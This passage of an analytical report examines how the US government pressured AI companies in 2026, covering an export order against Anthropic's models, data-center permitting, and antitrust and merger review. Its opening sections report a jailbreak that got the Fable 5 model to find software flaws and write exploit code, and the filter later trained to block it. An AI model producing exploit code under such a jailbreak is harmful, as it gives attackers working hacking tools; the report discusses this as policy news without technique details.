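A government official said the model had to stay locked down until national-security agencies had strengthened their own systems, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

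The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak had unlocked. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic says the jailbreak only got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic asked other models to write the same exploit, and all of them did, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wanted this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

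If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Officials may still have acted reasonably on 12 June, when they had a warning from a company that had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and similar calls from several others. The 90-minute deadline is harder to defend, since Anthropic says it had told the government about the release in advance and received approval.

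The order also didn't match the jailbreak very well. An American criminal could have used the same technique, but an export control restricts only foreigners. The order also covered Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use. The earlier dispute over the South Korean company explains Mythos 5's inclusion better than Amazon's report does. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that suspected access by a China-linked group was one reason for the order.

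### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Some officials seemed to care about the company's manner as much as its safeguards. A source familiar with the administration's thinking says in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might be enough. Amodei stayed largely out of the negotiations, which helped, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead.

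On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew all the controls. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

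In return, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also stops more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work it had been doing for nearly two years. It isn't clear which of these concessions mattered. Neither Anthropic's published commitments nor the reported contents of Lutnick's letters mention mass surveillance, autonomous weapons or an "all lawful uses" clause, so the company appears to have got its models back without giving up its earlier refusal.

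The shutdown had drawbacks for the government too. The administration had a programme to promote exports of American AI, and Ball said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to cut off all foreign use of the country's best models showed that its decision makers no longer considered the programme's strategy relevant. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop their own. These effects build up over years, so they may do little to prevent the next such order.

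### Evidence of a link to the Pentagon dispute

No public evidence shows that officials issued the order because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated. An official might be expected to say that even if they were related, but other facts also suggest they were separate. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. The argument about Mythos and China gave the government a separate motive. Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, and they later lifted them. On 19 June Trump said he didn't see the company as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" after the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

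The evidence for a link is circumstantial. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" showed he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The National Security Agency, which had pushed for controls, is part of his department, though it had kept its own contract with Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. An official said this was because no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

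The old quarrel probably affected how officials reacted, even if it didn't cause the order. Herrera and Nolan report that it had deepened hostility to Anthropic among Trump's technology advisers. One official said that some colleagues had argued for giving the company another chance and now felt betrayed. Because they trusted Anthropic so little, officials may have taken its claim that the jailbreak was minor as a sign that it didn't take security seriously. They might have believed another company. If so, a refusal can hurt a company even when nobody sets out to punish it.

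Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, has tied export controls to cooperation much more directly. In The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he vows to use them, among other powers, to check AI companies that don't cooperate with the government. This open threat doesn't reveal anyone's motive in June, but a company planning to refuse the government has to take it seriously.

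### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the same section.

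The second provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order, however, applied to foreigners from every country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, calls this mismatch odd and criticizes the letter for not explaining which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

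A more basic problem is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. A model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and the software that runs them. Anthropic keeps the weights on servers. A customer in Paris sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, but never receives the model.

Commerce's past statements support the view that remote access isn't an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a company doesn't export software by letting foreigners use it over the internet, as long as it doesn't transfer the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. For foreigners inside the United States, an export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't enough. The House also seems to have thought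 that Commerce lacked the power to regulate remote access, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology.

Commerce could reply that enough answers from a model can reveal how it works. Competitors can train their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the way the regulations treat a similar case weakens this argument. They don't count giving a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of effort.

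Export controls might also cover a model's answers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify, and the user clearly receives it. But the letter restricted the two models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to justify that by showing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block the dangerous answers. He considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

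Most of the order therefore looks vulnerable to challenge, because it depends on treating remote use as an export. The part about Anthropic's foreign employees is stronger, at least for those who work directly with the weights, because giving them access probably releases technology. A narrower letter that covered only weights would not affect customers, but it could still stop a company's foreign researchers from working on its best models. For a company developing a new model, that might be almost as damaging as the broader order, and harder to challenge.

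The government could also avoid the problem by writing a general rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define which capabilities concern it and use a temporary category on the control list. Developers would then know the limit, and officials would find it harder to single out one company.

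### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and needed it to build and run its product, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some controls under a separate law on economic emergencies.

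Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the suit was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so Commerce could send the same letter again based on the same reading of the law.

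A ruling might not have come in time to help anyway. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review, and the order lasted only 18 days. Anthropic had a product offline and was preparing a share sale, so it had good reason to negotiate whatever its chances in court.

### Pressure on other developers

No similar letter to another AI company has become public. Since these letters are confidential, this is only weak evidence that Commerce hasn't sent one. The four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had sent, or intended to send, letters to other frontier developers.

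On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners because the administration had asked it to, though the company isn't known to have received a letter. The request came two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best models for resisting a similar one. The day after the Anthropic order, a person familiar with it told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." OpenAI called its limited release a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process under June's executive order on AI security, and said that the government reviews weren't sustainable.

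OpenAI was in an easier position than Anthropic, because holding back a model that customers don't yet have is less painful than withdrawing one they already use. But accepting the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms in February didn't exempt OpenAI from this new demand.

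## Power, land and permits for data centers

Lutnick needed only one letter to restrict Anthropic's models. Nobody in Washington has that kind of control over a large data center in the United States, because many of the approvals it needs come from local councils, state agencies and electricity companies. But the president controls some of those approvals and can also offer help that a builder may badly want.

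### Who approves a data center

Suppose a company plans a one-gigawatt data center, which would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

| What it needs | Who usually decides | What the president's officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| Private land | Local: the city or county zones the site | Almost nothing |
| Federal land | Federal: the agency that manages it | Offer a lease, delay it or refuse |
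| Environmental review | Federal, if the project needs federal land or a federal permit; some states also require their own | Shorten or prolong the federal review |
| Air permit for turbines and backup generators | State or local, under federal law | Change the rules and object to some permits |
| Permit to fill wetlands or streams | Federal (the Army Corps of Engineers), with state approval | Grant, delay or refuse it |
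| Permit to discharge wastewater | State, in most of the country | Change the rules |
| Gas pipeline | Federal if it crosses a state line, otherwise state | Appoint the regulators and press them to hurry |
| Nuclear plant | Federal (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission), plus state approvals | Appoint the regulators and press them to hurry |
| Grid connection | The local utility, under state and federal rules | Propose new rules to the federal regulator |

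A company can avoid most of the federal steps by choosing its site carefully. If it builds on dry private land and buys electricity from the local utility, it may not need any federal permit to start building. If no federal decision is needed, there is no federal environmental review either.

Patel listed permits for new power plants among the ways the president could put pressure on AI companies. The president has fairly little leverage over a gas plant, which mostly needs state and local permits. In July 2025, the county health department in Memphis gave xAI an air permit for 15 gas turbines at its data center. He has more leverage over a nuclear plant, which can't run without a licence from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress set up the commission to be independent, but Trump fired one of its members in June 2025.

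### The 2025 permitting order

Trump's main attempt to speed up data center construction is his executive order of 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chips that supply them. A one-gigawatt project qualifies by size alone, so officials have little room to exclude a company they dislike from the program as a whole.

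Much of the order is about general rules. Trump told agencies to look for types of construction that could skip detailed environmental review, and told the Environmental Protection Agency to rewrite air and water regulations that slow these projects. Such changes help everyone who builds data centers, including a company that has refused the Pentagon.

Other parts let officials choose whom to help. The Commerce Department is to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what a project produces. Officials may also put a project on a public dashboard with a schedule for faster review. The Interior and Energy departments are to offer federal sites after consulting Commerce about which companies should get them, and the Pentagon can lease land on military bases. Lutnick and Hegseth, who both acted against Anthropic in 2026, each have a say over some of these benefits.

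The order also creates no legal rights, so a company that officials pass over can't sue them for violating it. The company could still bring a retaliation claim if it had evidence of their motive.

### The Energy Department's sites

The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites for AI data centers in April 2025. In July it chose four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. By October it had asked companies to submit proposals for every chosen site except Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

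In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, picked Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River site. Amentum is an engineering company that does a lot of government work. NNSA (2026) describes a one-gigawatt data center with about two gigawatts of its own generation, which would run on natural gas at first and later on nuclear power. The lease still depends on the negotiations, safety and security evaluations, and permits.

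An AI company that rented space there would have a federal agency as its ultimate landlord. The same agency issued stop-work orders against Anthropic in March, after Trump told the government to drop the company. A developer choosing tenants for the site might reasonably worry about leasing to a company that the agency had recently ordered to stop work.

### Connecting to the grid

A data center normally applies to its local utility for a connection. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., keeps no queue for large users and learns of their requests from utilities, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). A utility can seriously hinder a data center project without the president's involvement. Utility Dive (2026) reported in August that a developer had accused ComEd, an Illinois utility, of using its monopoly to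 block a planned data center. Microsoft was in a separate dispute over the terms for serving its data centers in Wisconsin.

The administration has tried to bring more of this process under federal rules. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting users that need more than 20 megawatts. He wanted standard studies and deposits, with large users paying the whole cost of the grid upgrades they need. But FERC had historically declined to regulate these connections, and its power to do so was in doubt, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

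*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC did less than the administration wanted. On 18 June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators either to defend their rules for large users or to propose better ones. FERC said the orders left states in charge of approving power plants and setting retail prices, and weren't meant to disrupt existing agreements. The orders don't cover utilities outside the six regions, and they didn't themselves change any rules.

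The new rules were still unsettled in late 2026. In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The major grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study power plants and large users together, and expects this to cut the interconnection process from two years to one (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*). PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

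None of this gives the president much leverage over a single company. Federal law forbids undue discrimination between transmission customers, so a grid operator can't give Anthropic worse terms than OpenAI for the same service. The president appoints FERC's commissioners and picks its chair, but this mostly gives him influence over policy for the whole industry. Even the Energy Department had to argue its case at FERC in October, when it wanted PJM to do more to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) calls the department's filing rare.

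### How officials halted offshore wind farms

There is no clear public case of federal officials withholding a data-center permit to punish an AI company. This is limited evidence of restraint, because a company that loses a competition for federal land may learn only that another company won. Federal treatment of offshore wind farms, which Trump often criticises, better shows how officials can use permits against projects they oppose.

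Revolution Wind is a 704-megawatt wind farm off Rhode Island, developed by the Danish company Ørsted. The Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) had already approved it, but on 22 August 2025 the bureau ordered a halt to all work at sea. BOEM's *Director's Order* (2025) vaguely explained that the halt would allow time to "address concerns that have arisen" during a review that Trump had ordered on his first day in office. By then the $6.2 billion project was 80% complete, according to E&E News' *Judge overturns stop-work order for Revolution Wind*.

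The company said the halt cost it $2.3 million a day. E&E News' *Offshore wind scores rare win in Trump era* reports that it also risked losing the specialised ships it needed, which were due to move to other projects at the end of the year. Judge Royce Lamberth blocked the order on 22 September and called it "the height of arbitrary and capricious". At the company's figure, a month's delay had cost about $71 million, or a little over 1% of the project's price, though losing the ships would have been much worse.

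The government didn't appeal. On 22 December the bureau again suspended work on Revolution Wind, along with four other projects, for 90 days, citing a risk that turbine blades would interfere with radar, according to Offshore (2026). By early February federal judges had let all five resume. Lamberth noted that the bureau had waited a month to act on the report behind its order and hadn't explained how stopping construction would reduce the risk, according to National Law Review. He also pointed to interviews in which Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had complained about wind power's cost and its effects on wildlife, which are unrelated to radar.

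New projects waited much longer for help from the courts. Trump had also frozen all new wind approvals on his first day in office, pending a review. Judge Patti Saris struck down the freeze more than ten months later, in December 2025, noting that the review had no expected end date. The Interior Department dropped its appeal in June 2026 (Farah and Clark, 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*). In August a court allowed the bureau to reconsider permits it had given another project, Atlantic Shores (Zhang, 2026, *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*).

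In October the Justice Department asked a court to send Revolution Wind's original approval back for further review, although construction had finished, according to WindAction's *Trump Administration asks court to let it re-evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*. Schuler (2026) reported in November that the wind farm had reached full operation anyway, in *Ørsted’s Revolution Wind Reaches Full Operations After Trump Administration Shutdowns*. The administration's attempts to revoke wind permits may have hurt its own plans. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a sponsor of a bipartisan permitting bill, responded to them by saying "this is how you blow up a permitting deal", according to DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ moves to revoke offshore wind permits, potentially threatening Senate permitting bill*.

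An AI company is less vulnerable than these developers were. Offshore wind farms stand on seabed that the federal government controls, so one bureau can stop all the work. To stop a data center on private land, officials would have to find a federal permit that it needs, and even then they might only be able to stop the work that the permit covers. A data center on federal land is more like an offshore wind farm in this respect.

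### Why money already spent matters

A company that hasn't started building can go elsewhere if it is refused a permit. Once it has built most of a data center, it can't move the foundations or the grid connection. It may also owe rent or interest while the site sits idle, and any chips it has bought lose value quickly as better ones come out. It would therefore accept much worse terms to resume work than it would have accepted at the start. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Officials who want a concession could gain more by waiting until the company has spent the money.

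The same spending can help a company in court. Revolution Wind (2026) argued in its amended complaint that it had spent billions of dollars relying on valid approvals. In January Lamberth found that the balance of harms clearly favoured letting work continue while the government looked for ways to reduce any new risk, according to E&E News' *Revolution Wind beats Trump in court, raising hope for other frozen projects*. A company that has only filed an application has no half-built project to show a judge. So halting construction probably does more damage per day, but officials may be able to delay a new application for longer.

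A company that rents computing from several cloud providers is harder to hit. The permits belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or whoever built the site, and the same buildings often serve other customers. To cut off Anthropic this way, officials would have to stop several large companies' projects on grounds that had nothing to do with those companies. Anthropic could also shift some of its work to another supplier if one site stalled, though spare capacity is scarce. (Renting doesn't protect it from the quieter pressure on cloud companies that worried Patel.)

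Anthropic Direct, the company's programme for leasing computing at new sites, may weaken this protection, because a site that partners build mainly for Anthropic is easier to single out. The partners would hold many of the permits, but Anthropic would bear much of the loss if the site opened late.

### When the neighbours object

Federal help is more useful where local governments or voters won't accept data centers. By November 2026, local opposition had led some communities to vote on measures about data centers.

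A president can't simply overrule a county that refuses to rezone farmland. But local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, though it's less clear whether it binds a private tenant there. If more towns turn data centers away, companies will compete harder for federal sites, and a company that has angered the administration will lose more by being left out. Officials might also find it easier to slow down a project that its neighbours already dislike, because they would be doing what local voters asked for and the company would struggle to show another motive.

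## Antitrust enforcement and merger review

A company can sometimes build a data center without a federal permit, but it can't complete a large acquisition until the Justice Department's Antitrust Division or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a chance to review it. The president can fire the division's head. Congress meant the FTC's commissioners to be more independent, but Trump fired the commission's two Democrats in March 2025.

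### How merger review works

A buyer and seller generally have to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of a deal worth more than $133.9 million, the 2026 threshold (PolicyRisk, *HSR Act*, 2026), though some larger deals are exempt. According to the FTC, one agency then reviews the deal, and the companies must usually wait 30 days before closing. If the agency does nothing in that time, they can close, whereas a sale that needs an export license can't go ahead until officials approve it.

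An agency that wants to know more sends both companies a "second request" for documents and data, and it may question executives under oath. The companies can't close until they have substantially complied and, in most cases, waited another 30 days. In a complex deal, complying typically takes six months to a year, according to the law firm Daeryun Law. The agency can then drop the matter, negotiate a settlement or, because it can't block a merger by itself, ask a court to stop the deal.

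Officials can also investigate deals too small to need a filing, often after they have closed, as the legal guide *Merger Investigations* explains. They can even challenge deals they previously cleared. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and sued over the purchase eight years later.

An investigation can end a deal without a lawsuit. In August 2022, Amazon agreed to buy iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, for about $1.7 billion. The FTC and European officials both investigated, and the Europeans objected. The companies abandoned the deal in January 2024, before the FTC had decided whether to sue. Amazon paid a $94 million termination fee, a small sum for a company of its size. iRobot laid off about a third of its staff and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. It had other problems, but the 17-month wait probably made them worse. During a long review, employees leave, customers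 put off purchases and the buyer's financing may expire.

Premerger review is confidential by law, according to the FTC's *Reporter Resources*, so outsiders can't compile a full list of the AI acquisitions awaiting approval in late 2026. They may also never learn why a particular review was slow.

### Which AI companies are exposed

The largest technology companies already face federal antitrust cases or investigations.

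| Company | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Internet search | A judge ruled against it in August 2024 but later declined to make it sell its Chrome browser; both sides appealed in early 2026 |
| Google | Advertising technology | A second judge ruled against it in April 2025 |
| Amazon | Treatment of sellers on its online store | The FTC sued in 2023; the court set a trial for February 2027 |
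| Meta | Purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | Meta won in November 2025; the FTC appealed |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, software licensing and AI | The FTC opened an investigation in late 2024 |

These matters all began before Trump's second term, under administrations of both parties, so they aren't punishments for refusing his demands. But his officials decide whether to settle, what to ask the judge for and whether to appeal, which gives the companies involved a reason to avoid another dispute with the government.

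An antitrust case against one company can also hurt another. In November 2024, as part of its search case against Google, the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic, in which Google had invested about $3 billion, objected, although nobody had accused it of anything. The department dropped that demand in March 2025.

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), described how the cloud companies had acquired financial rights and some influence over the developers, which had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' computing services. The staff worried that this would make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, but didn't conclude that anyone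 had broken the law.

Ties among AI companies give antitrust officials plenty to investigate. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They note that investment is sometimes circular, as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. These loops can be a sign of anticompetitive behaviour, though some are healthy.

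OpenAI and Anthropic also face an FTC investigation under consumer-protection law. It became public on 30 September 2026, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The agency was preparing to request documents and executives' testimony, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Because the investigation includes OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, it is poor evidence of retaliation against Anthropic.

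### Deals that avoid a filing

In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, and hired the company's two founders and some of its researchers. The deal gave Google much of what it might have wanted from an acquisition, while Character.AI remained a separate business.

The merger filing rules cover purchases of voting shares and assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, and hiring people isn't a purchase. Microsoft combined a non-exclusive licence with hiring in its March 2024 deal with Inflection, and Nvidia did the same with the chip designer Groq in December 2025 for a reported $20 billion.

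A deal that brings a start-up's researchers to a larger company without a formal acquisition avoids the premerger waiting period, when officials have the most power to cause delay. By the time they start asking questions, the researchers have already moved and the start-up's investors have their money. The antitrust laws still apply to the deal. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid review.

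### The steel price fight of 1962

President Kennedy's clash with the steel industry is probably the best-known case of a president using antitrust enforcement against companies that defied him. His administration had persuaded the steelworkers' union to accept a modest pay deal so that prices would stay level. On the evening of 10 April 1962, US Steel, the largest producer, announced that it would raise prices by an average of $6 a ton at midnight, according to Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Steel Announces Price Increases, Angering President Kennedy*. Most of its large competitors soon announced almost identical increases.

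Kennedy responded the next day in *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1962). He called the price rises a "wholly unjustifiable and irresponsible defiance of the public interest" and said they would add $1 billion to the cost of defense. He announced that the Justice Department and the FTC were looking into them and that the Pentagon was reviewing how they affected its purchasing. He conceded that the companies had never promised to hold prices down and that he had never asked them to.

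Realtime 1960s' *Robert F. Kennedy Orders Grand Jury Investigation into Steel Companies* reports that on 12 April Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, ordered a grand jury investigation under the Sherman Act, the main law against price-fixing. The president of Bethlehem Steel had reportedly told stockholders that prices shouldn't rise, shortly before his company raised them. He said reporters had misquoted him. FBI agents sought out reporters to check, and woke at least one before dawn, according to Time.

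The administration also used its buying power, ordering the Pentagon to buy "where possible" from companies that hadn't raised prices, according to OnTheIssues. The Pentagon gave one contract to the only other supplier that could make a particular military steel, according to the blog Daily Kos. But Kennedy had admitted at his news conference that, with nearly the whole industry raising prices, "the amount of choice we have is somewhat limited."

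On 13 April, Inland Steel and Kaiser Steel said they wouldn't raise prices, and Bethlehem cancelled its increase. US Steel did the same late that afternoon, 72 hours after announcing its own increase, according to Realtime 1960s. Wheeling Steel was the last to give in, the following day, according to Papers Past's *Steel Inquiry After Price Retreat*.

The antitrust investigation can't fully explain why the steel companies gave way, because it had barely begun. Once Inland and Kaiser held their prices, US Steel would have been charging $6 a ton more than they did for much the same product. In a second *President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1962), on 18 April, Kennedy gave competition part of the credit. Time later wrote that the refusal of Inland's chairman, Joseph Block, to raise prices had forced the rest of the industry to give in. Government pressure may have contributed to that refusal.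 According to Realtime 1960s' *President Brought Multi-Faceted Pressure to Bear on Steel Industry Titans*, officials had been privately urging the companies that hadn't yet raised prices to hold back. Steel executives also had reason to fear the grand jury, which could bring criminal charges and continued its work after they gave way.

The episode frightened companies in other industries. Time reported that the president of Levi Strauss dropped a planned 3% rise in the price of jeans, though he said his business had "absolutely no relation to steel". The effect on steelmakers didn't last long. When they raised selected prices in 1963, Kennedy protested only mildly, according to Time.

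Kennedy had a plausible legal reason for the investigation, because companies with different costs had all raised prices by about the same amount within a day or so. An AI company that rejects a contract clause on its own gives officials no such reason, but several companies that agree to reject it together might. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly stopped representing poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though they argued that the boycott was political speech. AI companies resisting mass surveillance would have a stronger defence, since they wouldn't be asking for more money, but antitrust law still gives them a reason to be careful about coordinating a refusal.

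### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement

The best-documented recent dispute about politics in merger review concerns alleged favouritism towards a company. In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations, behind Cisco. The Justice Department investigated for a year and sued in January 2025. The fullest account of what happened next is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), in which Judge P. Casey Pitts drew on evidence gathered by a group of states.

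HPE hired three people with connections to the administration. One of them, William Levi, had helped pick candidates for the Justice Department's senior jobs. Another, Mike Davis, was a friend of Gail Slater, the new head of the Antitrust Division. HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software and to invest more than $70 billion in the United States over five years. The investment pledge was unrelated to competition in wireless networks.

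Slater's staff wanted HPE to sell Juniper's wireless business instead. Her deputy Roger Alford testified that, according to Slater, Davis told her to approve the settlement or "I will destroy your job at the DOJ." HPE then appealed to two officials above her. The third adviser, Arthur Schwartz, made a national-security case for the merger to the CIA and the Pentagon.

The department settled in late June 2025, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE agreed to license the software and sell a product line with about 0.1% of the market, and the final terms left out the investment promise. That month another of Slater's deputies, Bill Rinner, had said in a speech that the division wouldn't use the threat of enforcement to pursue policy goals beyond the law. The department fired him and Alford in July for "insubordination". Slater resigned in February 2026.

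Pitts approved the settlement in August 2026. He found that HPE had failed to disclose some of its meetings with officials and that the department hadn't listed all the alternatives it had considered. But the Tunney Act, which requires a judge to review these settlements, doesn't let the judge reject one solely because of how the two sides reached it. If Pitts had rejected the settlement, the department could have dropped the lawsuit, which would have let the merger go ahead with no conditions. Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts questioned whether the act still has any practical effect.

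The lobbying may not have changed the result. *HPE urges US court to approve Juniper merger settlement* (Fortes, 2026) reports HPE's argument that the claims of undue influence had no legal or factual basis. The Justice Department called the deal a "prudent compromise" (Koenig, 2025, *DOJ Defends HPE Merger Deal As 'Prudent Compromise'*). The merged company would have had about 27% of the market, below the 30% at which courts generally presume that a merger is illegal. The department's staff may have advised against suing.

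But Alford also said that officials in the department thought some companies and lawyers deserved special treatment and regarded others as "enemies". A company that had publicly refused the Pentagon would presumably be among the enemies. The Tunney Act would do little to protect it, because judges don't review decisions to refuse a settlement or continue an investigation.

### Other evidence of political influence

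Congress passed the Tunney Act in 1974 after a similar controversy. The Nixon administration had let the conglomerate ITT keep an insurance company it had bought, and critics alleged that ITT had offered to help pay for the 1972 Republican convention in return. Nixon also considered using antitrust suits to influence television coverage. On a 1971 White House tape, he told an aide that threatening the networks with a suit might be more useful than filing one. The government sued all three networks the next year.

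Merger conditions can also have political aims. In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on the condition that it not steer clients' spending away from publishers because of their politics, unless a client asked it to. The FTC said this would prevent agencies from coordinating boycotts, and conservatives who had complained about such boycotts also wanted the restriction.

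*The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2020) compared the outcomes of many merger reviews and suggests that the antitrust agencies respond to political pressure. Companies got more favourable results if they were based in the districts or states of powerful members of Congress who sat on the committees overseeing the agencies. To check that the politicians were the cause, the researchers looked at events that changed a company's links to them for reasons unrelated to the merger. But the study is about help from Congress, and a president punishing a company might meet more resistance from staff and judges.

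### Why this works better against large companies

Antitrust enforcement gives officials the most leverage over a company that keeps buying others. Google agreed in March 2025 to pay $32 billion for the security company Wiz and waited until November for the Justice Department to clear the purchase. A company that wants several such approvals during a president's term has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant them.

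Anthropic has grown mainly by training models and renting computing power, neither of which needs merger approval. An antitrust investigation would mean legal fees and take up its executives' time, but it could keep selling Claude during one. Officials would have to persuade a judge before they could break up a company or block a purchase, and the search case against Google took almost four years to reach its first ruling. Officials who wanted to hurt Anthropic within weeks would do better to issue an export order like the one in June or end a contract.

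Some young companies are more exposed. A start-up that is running out of money and needs a buyer could fail during a long review, as iRobot's experience suggests. Officials could also pressure Anthropic through its main cloud suppliers, all of which have antitrust troubles. Since its share sale in November, Anthropic has also had the cash and publicly traded shares to make large acquisitions, each of which would need a filing.

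## Whether courts end a punishment in time

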